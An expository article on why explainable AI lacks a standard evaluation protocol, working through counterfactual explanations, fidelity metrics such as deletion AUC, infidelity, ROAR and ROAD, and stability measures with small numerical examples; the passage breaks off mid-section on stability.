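# Why explainable AI has no standard evaluation protocol, and what that means for benchmarking counterfactual explanations

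## What is being evaluated, and what would a common protocol fix?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods to show why a model produced a particular output. Many accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the learned numbers. Researchers therefore often use "post hoc" methods, which explain a model's individual predictions with a separate algorithm after the model has been trained. They have proposed many such algorithms and dozens of metrics for scoring them, but have not agreed on which metrics to use, how to compute them, or which data and models to test on.

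### Two explanations of one refusal

An invented loan applicant earns 30,000 a year and has 2,000 in savings. The bank's model gives one point for every thousand of income and two for every thousand of savings, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 40 points. She has 34, so the bank refuses her. Real credit models use many more features and rarely reduce to a sum, but this example is enough to show the two kinds of explanation.

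A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. One way to get these numbers is to compare the applicant with a reference, such as an average applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000, who scores 50. Her score is 16 points lower, with income contributing −10 and savings −6. Two popular attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. With the average applicant as its reference, SHAP would return exactly −10 and −6 here.

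A counterfactual explanation is a change to an input that would change the model's prediction to a desired one. For example, if the applicant had earned 36,000, the bank would have approved her loan. She can learn from this how far she is from approval, which she can't learn from the attribution, but not how much her savings counted against her. Savings of 5,000 with her actual income would also have brought her to 40 points, so the counterfactual is not unique.

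### How the counterfactual search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations for automated decisions. They wanted something that a person could use to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without seeing inside the model. They defined a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain variables had certain values and produced one score, and that other values, with everything else constant, would have produced another. Their search for one looks like this:

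min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f the trained model and y′ the desired output. The model stays fixed and only x′ changes. The first term is the squared difference between the prediction for x′ and y′, and the second is the distance between x′ and x. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. Maximising over λ rules out any miss, because if the prediction differs from y′, raising λ can make the total arbitrarily large. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ and repeat until the prediction is close enough to y′.

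For the distance they suggest adding up the change in each feature after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies across the dataset:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose this deviation is 12,000 for income and 1,500 for savings. The extra 6,000 of income is then a distance of 0.5 and the extra 3,000 of savings is a distance of 2, so the search returns the income change. Without the division, it would return the savings change, because 3,000 is less than 6,000. With straight-line distance in plain currency, the nearest approved point changes both features, to an income of 31,200 and savings of 4,400. All three counterfactuals reach 40 points, and each is the closest by its own measure.

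The stopping rule also matters. With the scaled distance and λ at 0.01, the best x′ is an income of about 31,800, still well short of approval. At λ = 1 it is about 35,960, or 39.96 points. If the search stopped there, the applicant would get advice that fails. The counterfactual would lack validity, which means that the model gives a counterfactual the desired prediction.

Wachter and colleagues showed on a real dataset how the choice of distance changes a counterfactual. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. They tried three distances on the same network for a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Unscaled squared distance gave a counterfactual with an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible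 grade average of −1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The distance in the formula above left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. They called their preferred distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task, so a benchmark still has to settle which distance to use.

### The parts of a protocol

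An evaluation protocol is a fixed set of data, models, preprocessing, metrics and rules for combining results, under which researchers compare methods. Spelled out, it has to settle eight things:

- the datasets
- the preprocessing
- the models to explain
- the inputs to explain
- the settings of each method
- the exact definition of each metric
- the treatment of failures
- the rule for combining scores

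Preprocessing alone can change a score. *Benchmarking Instance-Centric Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) used five public tabular datasets, rescaled the numerical features and replaced each categorical feature with one yes/no column per category. This turned the 12 features of Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, into 98 columns, and the 20 features of German Credit into 58. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's type of job, it changes one feature before the conversion but two columns after it, because one column switches off and another switches on. Sparsity, the number of features changed, therefore doubles for the same counterfactual.

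The choice of model matters at least as much. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a gradient boosted tree to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit dataset. Fewer than half of them worked on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On a breast-cancer dataset, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single variable for a linear regression but none for a random forest, though the two models had similarly low error. A method could therefore appear to produce sparse counterfactuals in one study and not in another only because the studies used different models.

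The evaluator also has to choose which applicants to explain. An applicant with 39 points needs a smaller change than one with 34, so a sample full of near misses improves every method's score on proximity, the distance between the original input and the counterfactual.

Settings are harder to standardise, because each method has its own. LIME's output depends on how wide a neighbourhood it samples and how many altered copies it makes, and SHAP's depends on the reference data. If the average applicant in the loan example is replaced with one who earns 32,000, has 4,000 saved and just reaches 40 points, the contributions become −2 for income and −4 for savings, and the order of importance flips. Bordt and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal with a toy dataset of two population groups. When they changed the reference for one person's prediction from that person's group to the whole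 dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

Moreira and colleagues computed distance in four ways: the sum of absolute changes, the straight-line distance, the scaled sum from Wachter's formulation, and the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between features into account. They reported sparsity as both the number and the share of features changed. A common protocol would have to specify which of these measures decides a comparison.

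A common protocol needs a rule for failures because counterfactual algorithms often return nothing. Coverage is the share of inputs for which a method returns a counterfactual, and Moreira and colleagues measured it by running each algorithm five times on every test case. A method with low coverage can look better than it is because its average distance leaves out the hard cases. Suppose one method succeeds on only the 60 easiest of 100 applicants, with an average distance of 0.5, while a second succeeds on all 100, with an average of 0.8. The second may still do better on the 60 applicants they share, averaging 0.4 on those and 1.4 on the other 40.

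Even with all of this in place, someone must combine several sets of scores into a verdict. Averaging over datasets, counting wins and setting a minimum standard on one metric can each produce a different winner. Moreira and colleagues named one algorithm best on distance and sparsity, but another best once they also considered whether the counterfactuals kept fixed traits such as gender unchanged.

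### Why classification accuracy is easier

Researchers who compare classifiers face many of the same choices about data, splits and settings, but they also have labels. If the bank's records show who repaid, each prediction about a past borrower is right or wrong, and accuracy is the share that is right. The records don't include correct explanations to compare against. Bordt and colleagues liken asking which of two post-hoc explanations is "more correct" to asking the same of two ways of grouping unlabelled data. They think sanity checks can rule out unreasonable methods, but that the reasonable ones can't be ranked by correctness.

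Counterfactuals are a little easier to check than attributions. Anyone with access to the bank's model can enter an income of 36,000 and see whether it approves the loan, but no such query can show whether −10 is the right attribution for income. However, many counterfactuals can be valid for the same person. Using a common black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset and saw no principled way to choose among them.

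### Three levels of evaluation

Without labels, an evaluator needs another standard. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted the options into three levels, and much of the later literature uses its terms.

Application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to experts doing their real work. Loan officers might look for errors in the bank's decisions with and without explanations, and the evaluator would count the errors they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline. This level tests directly whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

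Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. A counterfactual explanation nearly gives the answer to this last task, so using the task to compare counterfactuals with another kind of explanation would favour counterfactuals.

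In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as sparsity or distance, without involving people. Nearly all benchmarks use this approach because a computer can score thousands of explanations overnight. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that such proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also wanted to learn which proxies suit which uses by filling in a large table of real tasks and methods, but acknowledged that this would be expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

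A common protocol could exist at any of the three levels. The dispute over metrics for fidelity (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does) and stability (how little the explanation changes when the input, random seed or model changes slightly) is mostly about the third level.

### The claim about counterfactual benchmarks

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim saw "little consensus" on how to evaluate interpretability for benchmarking. Moreira and colleagues discussed the problem of validating counterfactual explanations in the September 2022 version of their paper. They wrote that XAI in general has no standardised evaluation, and that this makes a benchmark for counterfactuals harder to develop. In their conclusion, they wrote that the field "still needs a standardized evaluation framework".

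For this claim, they cited the paper by Bordt and colleagues and two 2021 papers by Mythreyi Velmurugan, Chun Ouyang, Moreira herself and Renuka Sindhgatta. The 2021 papers concern the fidelity and stability of explanations for predictions about business processes, such as whether a patient will return to the emergency room.

The same four researchers had set out their approach a year earlier in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which tested LIME and SHAP on records from a factory, a hospital and a lender. They found that the usual fidelity tests, which delete the most influential features and check how the prediction changes, came mostly from work on text and images and did not suit tables. Their model, XGBoost, fills in missing values automatically, so deleting a feature does not really remove it. They replaced deletion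 with random new values and also wrote their own stability measure for feature weights. This is decent evidence for the first half of the claim, since a team with an ordinary tabular problem had to build its own tests. But LIME and SHAP are both attribution methods, and the study contains no counterfactuals.

Bordt and colleagues do discuss both kinds. They focus on disputes in which the party giving the explanation has an interest in hiding something, as a bank might from a rejected applicant, but they also argue more generally that the lack of a ground truth (a known correct explanation against which to check others) hinders automatic scoring of explanations. If they are right, the evaluation problems for attributions and counterfactuals share a cause, but it doesn't follow that the first problem makes the second worse. Researchers could agree on how to measure the fidelity of an attribution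 and still have over 100 valid counterfactuals per person to choose from.

The lack of a standard protocol for explainable AI could harm counterfactual benchmarks more directly. Evaluations of attributions and counterfactuals use much the same datasets, preprocessing, models and test inputs, so a settled protocol for attributions would have given the builders of counterfactual benchmarks most of these ready-made. Moreira and colleagues, however, took their metrics from earlier work on counterfactuals, and their main quantitative scores, for distance, sparsity and coverage, do not depend on any attribution metric.

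The paper appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in June 2024, by then with 25 datasets instead of five. Its abstract criticizes the metrics themselves and doesn't mention a missing standard. It argues that current metrics lead to biased and unreliable conclusions without a guarantee of plausibility, which here means that a counterfactual leaves immutable features unchanged. That objection would stand even if every researcher used the same metrics in the same way.

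## Why do fidelity metrics disagree about the same explanation?

Most computed fidelity measures are variations on the deletion test that Velmurugan and colleagues found unsuited to tabular data. They differ in which features the evaluator removes, what replaces them, and which change in the output counts as good. These choices alone can reverse a ranking, even for a model with three features.

### Four measures

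In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score, such as a probability, for the class it predicted for the input x. This class stays fixed when the input is altered, even if the model would then predict a different one.

Two of the measures come from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a rationale, and they treat an explanation as a rationale too: a set R of words that supposedly drove the prediction. They score it in two ways:

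sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning that the chosen words alone nearly reproduce the original score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls when those words are removed. An attribution gives every word a number, so the evaluator first has to choose which words to test. DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by attribution and take the top k, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. They run the model once on those words alone and once on the remaining words. Since the result depends on k, they also repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the scores.

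Deletion area under the curve (deletion AUC) avoids choosing a single cut-off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed it for image classifiers:

1. Record the model's score for the intact image.
2. Set the most important remaining pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time.
3. Run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

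If h₀ is the score for the intact image and hᵢ the score after step i of n, the area is

deletion AUC = (1/n) · Σ ½(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the score collapsed early. Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with insertion, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance. A large area is good for insertion.

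Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and deletion AUC use only the order of the attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also uses their size:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input. The explanation's predicted drop in the model's score is φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature. The evaluator runs the model on the changed input, squares the difference between the predicted and actual drops, and averages the squares over many random changes. Lower is better, and zero means that the attributions predicted every drop exactly.

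### A model with three features

Take a model with this score:

s = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃

All three features equal 1, so the score is 0.9. Removing a feature means setting its value to 0. Features x₁ and x₂ are substitutes, like two documents that each prove a borrower's income. Either feature alone adds 0.6 to the score, and having both adds nothing more.

Suppose one explanation names only x₁ and another names only x₃.

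| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

{x₁} is clearly better on sufficiency, because x₁ alone recovers most of the score, but worse on comprehensiveness, because x₂ fully compensates for its removal.

Infidelity can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Suppose attribution A is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and attribution B is (0, 0, 0.2). A splits the 0.6 equally between the two substitute features, as SHAP would with zeros as its reference. B comes from occlusion, which removes each feature on its own and records the drop in output.

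| Features removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by A | Drop predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, A has an infidelity of (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06 and B has 0. If the evaluator removes two at a time, A still has 0.06, but B has 0.36/3 = 0.12. Both average 0.06 over all six removals. Three papers could therefore report "infidelity" for the same model, input and attributions, and reach three different conclusions about which attribution is more faithful.

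The order of removal causes a similar problem for the curve-based metrics. Removing x₁, then x₂, then x₃ takes the score from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The deletion AUC is about 0.57, the lowest and therefore best possible. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ gives 0.70, the worst possible. Yet that order is the best for insertion starting from all zeros, also with an area of 0.70. The best deletion order removes the substitutes x₁ and x₂ first, because the score can't fall far until both are gone. The best insertion order restores one of them last, because it adds nothing once the other is present.

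*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a comparable trade-off in images. Maps that mark a few regions sharply tend to score well on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper uses this to explain why its own method leads on deletion while RISE, the explanation method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the two metrics, excels at insertion.

Such reversals don't have to happen. In the original tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion and insertion ranked four explanation methods in the same order on both networks tested. DeYoung and colleagues got mixed results when they compared three ways of scoring words: LIME, the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) and its attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to a later step). Gradients and attention came out in opposite order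 on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in five of the seven datasets, though often by small margins. LIME was the best of the three on both measures in six of the seven. Metrics can therefore agree on which method is clearly best and still rank the others differently, and larger experiments have since measured how often metrics disagree.

### No correct explanation to check against

Researchers don't know the correct attribution for ordinary models, so they can't identify and discard metrics that rank a wrong one above it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

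The three-feature model suggests that the difficulty would remain even with complete information about a model, since we have the full formula and it still doesn't settle whether A or B is correct. B gives the exact effect of removing any single feature. A gives the effect of removing x₁ and x₂ together, and its values add up to 0.8, the amount the model's output drops when all three features are removed.

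Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this by working out which attribution has the lowest infidelity for several kinds of change to the input. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and occlusion is best for setting one feature at a time to zero. The Shapley value, the game-theoretic division that SHAP uses, is best for removing random groups of features with a particular weighting by group size. Several well-known methods are therefore each the best possible explanation under some version of the same metric, so the evaluator's choice of version largely determines which method scores best.

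Without correct explanations to compare against, researchers can still test metrics on obviously bad ones. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested nine real explanation methods alongside three dummy maps: random noise, an edge-detection filter and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. None of the six fidelity metrics consistently ranked all three dummies poorly across the models and datasets. An edge filter may well mark some pixels that the network uses, so a middling rank for it proves little. But random noise also ranked well on the deletion metric with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and that is harder to justify.

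### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models can't run with a missing input, so the evaluator has to fill the gap with a baseline value. The choice of baseline matters, as it did for SHAP in the loan example, where using a borderline applicant as the reference instead of the average one made savings look more important than income. Zero would be a worse baseline than either. Replacing the applicant's income of 30,000 with zero takes away 30 points and makes the refusal firmer, so income would get a negative comprehensiveness score as a reason for the refusal.

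Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the main things that an "absent" feature can mean:

- The evaluator uses one fixed reference, such as zeros or the average input.
- The evaluator draws replacement values from a reference population and averages the model's outputs, ignoring how the missing features relate to those that remain.
- The evaluator averages only over values that go with the features that remain.

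Drawing values from the whole population gives the same answer as drawing only compatible values when the features are independent, but features in lending data rarely are. Drawing income from all applicants might pair an income of 300,000 with savings of 2,000. Drawing it only from applicants with about 2,000 in savings avoids such odd profiles, but the evaluator has to estimate how the features vary together. It also changes what the score measures, because if postcode predicts income, postcode can seem to matter to a model that uses income but not postcode.

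Even within one paper, the baseline may change from metric to metric. Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted regions with a constant value but started insertion from a blurred image. They didn't use blur for deletion because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from its surroundings. For insertion, they chose a blurred background to avoid the sharp edges that appear when fragments of an image sit on a blank canvas.

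Stassin and colleagues tested how the baseline affects fidelity metrics by running each metric on 2,000 photographs with black, white, random and uniform replacement values. They compared the resulting rankings of methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For deletion, τ was below 0.2 for some pairs of baselines, so changing the replacement values preserved little of the original ranking. Only the selectivity metric kept τ above 0.85 for every pair. This may be because it removes square patches instead of scattered pixels, though the experiment didn't isolate that effect. Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several baselines, which shows the dependence but doesn't settle which baseline to use when the results conflict.

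### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike any image in the network's training data. If the network's score falls, the pixels marked as important in the explanation may be important to its prediction, or the network may have failed because the image is strange.

Hooker and colleagues separated the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs in an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images evidently remained, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs. A deletion test on the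 original network would have counted the whole drop as evidence about which pixels matter.

Removing part of an input can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of an oval region restored to a blank canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon" because of its outline. In text, a few words without their sentences are also an unusual input. DeYoung and colleagues found some negative sufficiency scores, meaning the model was more confident with the fragments than with the whole document. The rest of the document may have supported a different label, or the model may behave erratically on fragments, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

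This weakness also makes the metric easy to game. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, proposed a standard form for documenting metrics and filled one in for deletion AUC. They warn that a method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal produces bizarre images. They also list correlated features as a known cause of failure, because a good explanation can score badly when the model relies on a correlated feature that hasn't been removed yet. Their card describes a good result as a high score, while Petsiuk and colleagues count a small area under the curve as good, so a protocol has to specify even whether higher or lower is better.

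### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs by making them familiar. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
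4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, training five networks each time to average out chance.

The better the attribution method, the more the accuracy should fall. Random rankings and an edge filter serve as controls, since a method that depends on the model should beat both.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested its procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried any information about the label. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the four useful features were still in place, so the worst ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone. On photographs,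 the basic attribution methods did no better under ROAR than random rankings. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did.

The ROAR study needed 540 altered image datasets, and few researchers have the resources to repeat that for each new method. ROAR also tests retrained models instead of the model that the attributions are supposed to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) objects on this ground that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the bank's records include income and tax paid, and its model uses only income. An attribution that gives all the credit to income is correct. But after the evaluator removes income and retrains, the new model can use tax paid instead, so accuracy barely falls and the correct attribution gets a poor score.

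Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both limits. They argued that when accuracy does fall, the removed features very probably mattered to the original model too. For redundant features, they expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last of the interchangeable features was removed, so they measured it at several levels of removal. These measurements can reveal that a redundant group exists, but not how an attribution should share credit within the group, which is where A and B differ.

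### ROAD: hiding the shape of the gap

Retraining creates a further problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) used ROAR but noted that the retrained network gains a new clue, the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed how serious this can be. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

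They expressed the leak in terms of mutual information, written I(·;·), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information that the filled image carries about the class, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the surviving pixels. The second term is the information in the mask, which is the shape of the gap. The third term can cancel the second, but it shrinks to zero if the network can work out the mask from the image, as it can when every gap is filled with the same conspicuous colour.

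Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps so that they are hard to spot. Their method, remove and debias (ROAD), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the second and third terms nearly cancel. They also found that, with this filling, skipping the retraining did not change the results much. Skipping it reduced computation by up to 99% and let them test the original model instead of a retrained one. Earlier procedures often gave contradictory rankings depending on whether the evaluator removed the most or the least important pixels first, and ROAD made those rankings much more consistent.

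Consistent rankings can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring an attribution map improves its score under ROAR, and that ROAD does not remove this bias. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a map without using the model again can't add information about the model, so a blurred map should not count as more faithful. Blurring probably improves the score because it gathers the removed pixels into solid patches. The network can reconstruct an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole.

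ROAD's way of filling gaps is also specific to images, where adjacent pixels usually resemble each other. Adjacent columns in a table may be unrelated, so benchmarks on tabular data, including most counterfactual benchmarks, would need another method.

### Disagreement by definition

Better baselines and fillings would make each metric more reliable, but different metrics could still disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One example covers all three pairs of metrics, using a model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all are on. In this example, infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's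 top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first, again because the features interact. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the model's score by 12 points, more than removing any other feature, yet the model scores only 1 when it has just features 1 and 2. This happens even though turning a feature on never lowers the score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common in trained models.

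Shanklin and colleagues then split each measure into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs the evaluator runs the model on. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good response to each one. The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form and showed that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table shows four of them, along with deletion AUC, which they treat as a variant of insertion.

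| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the chosen features | Score that remains (higher is better) | None needed, one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the chosen features | Drop in score (larger is better) | None needed, one comparison |
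| Deletion AUC | The input at each step of removal | Score that remains (lower is better) | Weighted mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without a random group of features, all groups of one size | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the group's attributions | Correlation |

The split lets us identify the source of a disagreement. When the infidelity ranking of A and B reversed, only the comparisons had changed, from single features to pairs. Faithfulness correlation reverses even more sharply on the same example. With single features, it is −1 for A and +1 for B, and with pairs the signs swap.

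Two measures can also disagree when they make the same comparisons. Doubling every number in A gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.4). If we remove features in pairs, the correlation is still +1, against −1 for B, because doubling doesn't affect a correlation. But infidelity rises to about 0.55, against 0.12 for B, because the predicted drops are far too large. Which attribution is better depends on whether the numbers should predict the size of each drop or only which drops are larger.

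Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity metrics disagree because they measure different quantities. Each metric has an exact value for a given model, input and explanation, so more careful measurement would not make them agree. The values differ because the metrics are based on different interpretations of the explanation. "These words matter" can mean that the model needs the words or that the words are enough by themselves. In their view, requiring an explanation to be accurate does not determine which meaning to use, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. Their framework covers attributions and rationales for a fixed model, which excludes ROAR because it trains new models. They add that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations.

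## What does stability measure, and why is there no agreed test of it?

A stability metric compares explanations with one another, rather than with the model as a fidelity metric does, so the evaluator doesn't need a ground truth or a baseline value. Although this should make stability easier to standardise, there is no agreed test because researchers use the word for at least three properties, the tests have settings that change the score, and nobody can say in general how stable a correct explanation should be.

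### Three kinds of stability

Stability most often means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Two applicants with nearly the same income and savings should get nearly the same attribution (or, with counterfactuals, nearly the same advice). It can also mean that repeated runs agree, so if the bank explains the same refusal twice, the two attributions should match. LIME can fail here because it makes new, randomly altered copies of the input each time. In a third sense, an applicant's attribution shouldn't change much if the bank retrains its model on the same records with a different random seed.

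An algorithm can have one kind of stability without another. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, uses no random sampling, so it gives identical results on every run. But if a tree splits applicants at an income of 36,000, people just above and just below the split can get quite different attributions.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers that proposed evaluation metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They use "continuity" for stability across similar inputs and "consistency" for stability across repeated runs, but have no separate heading for stability under retraining. Of the six groups of metrics that alter the model, they place four under fidelity and two under continuity.

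Stability under retraining is also the hardest to defend as a goal. Suppose the bank's records contain both income and tax paid, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on tax. If the attributions are the same for both models, they must be wrong about at least one.

### Measuring the change between similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate:

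L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x:  ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, and the double bars stand for straight-line length. The evaluator searches the neighbourhood of x for the input whose attributions differ most from those of x, relative to its distance from x. A lower value means the explanation is more stable.

The ratio can grow without limit. Many neural networks consist of units that output max(0, z), and the gradient of such a network jumps at certain points, so two inputs on either side of a jump can be as close as one likes. Yeh and colleagues therefore dropped the division and called the result max-sensitivity:

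max-sensitivity(x) = max over x′ within r of x:  ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

This stays finite as long as the attributions do, and an evaluator can estimate it by drawing random neighbours.

Neither formula specifies how to scale the features. In the loan example, the contributions relative to the average applicant are (income − 40) and 2 × (savings − 5), in thousands. An extra thousand of income changes the attribution by 1 and an extra thousand of savings changes it by 2, so L is 2 for every applicant. If the evaluator first divides each feature by its median absolute deviation, 12,000 for income and 1,500 for savings, one unit of income changes the attribution by 12 and one unit of savings changes it by 3. L is then 12, and income has replaced savings as the less stable feature. The contributions and the gradient both describe this simple model exactly, but the gradient is the same for every applicant,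 so its L is 0 under either scaling.

Doubling every attribution doubles both scores, so an evaluator has to put two methods' outputs on a common scale before comparing them, but neither formula specifies how. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no value is ideal everywhere and use their estimate only to compare methods.

Measured stability also depends on how one searches for the worst neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and searched a box around each input instead of a ball, because a box is easier to search. They allowed 200 neighbours per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they were. Even so, methods of this kind, which query the model on altered inputs, were generally less stable than gradient-based ones.

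Small changes make little sense for categorical features such as type of offence. For COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each person only with similar people among about 600 test cases, so the score depends on who is in the test set.

These measurements did reveal a problem. A photograph of a bull mastiff and an altered copy look almost the same to a person, and the classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but their gradient maps were very different.

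### Why high stability is not good in itself

An algorithm that returns −10 for income and −6 for savings to every applicant is perfectly stable by both formulas. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation like this always gets the best possible sensitivity score, although it contains no information about the model.

Correct explanations can also be very unstable. For example, the function f(x) = max(0, x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. The table compares four attributions for two inputs 0.02 apart.

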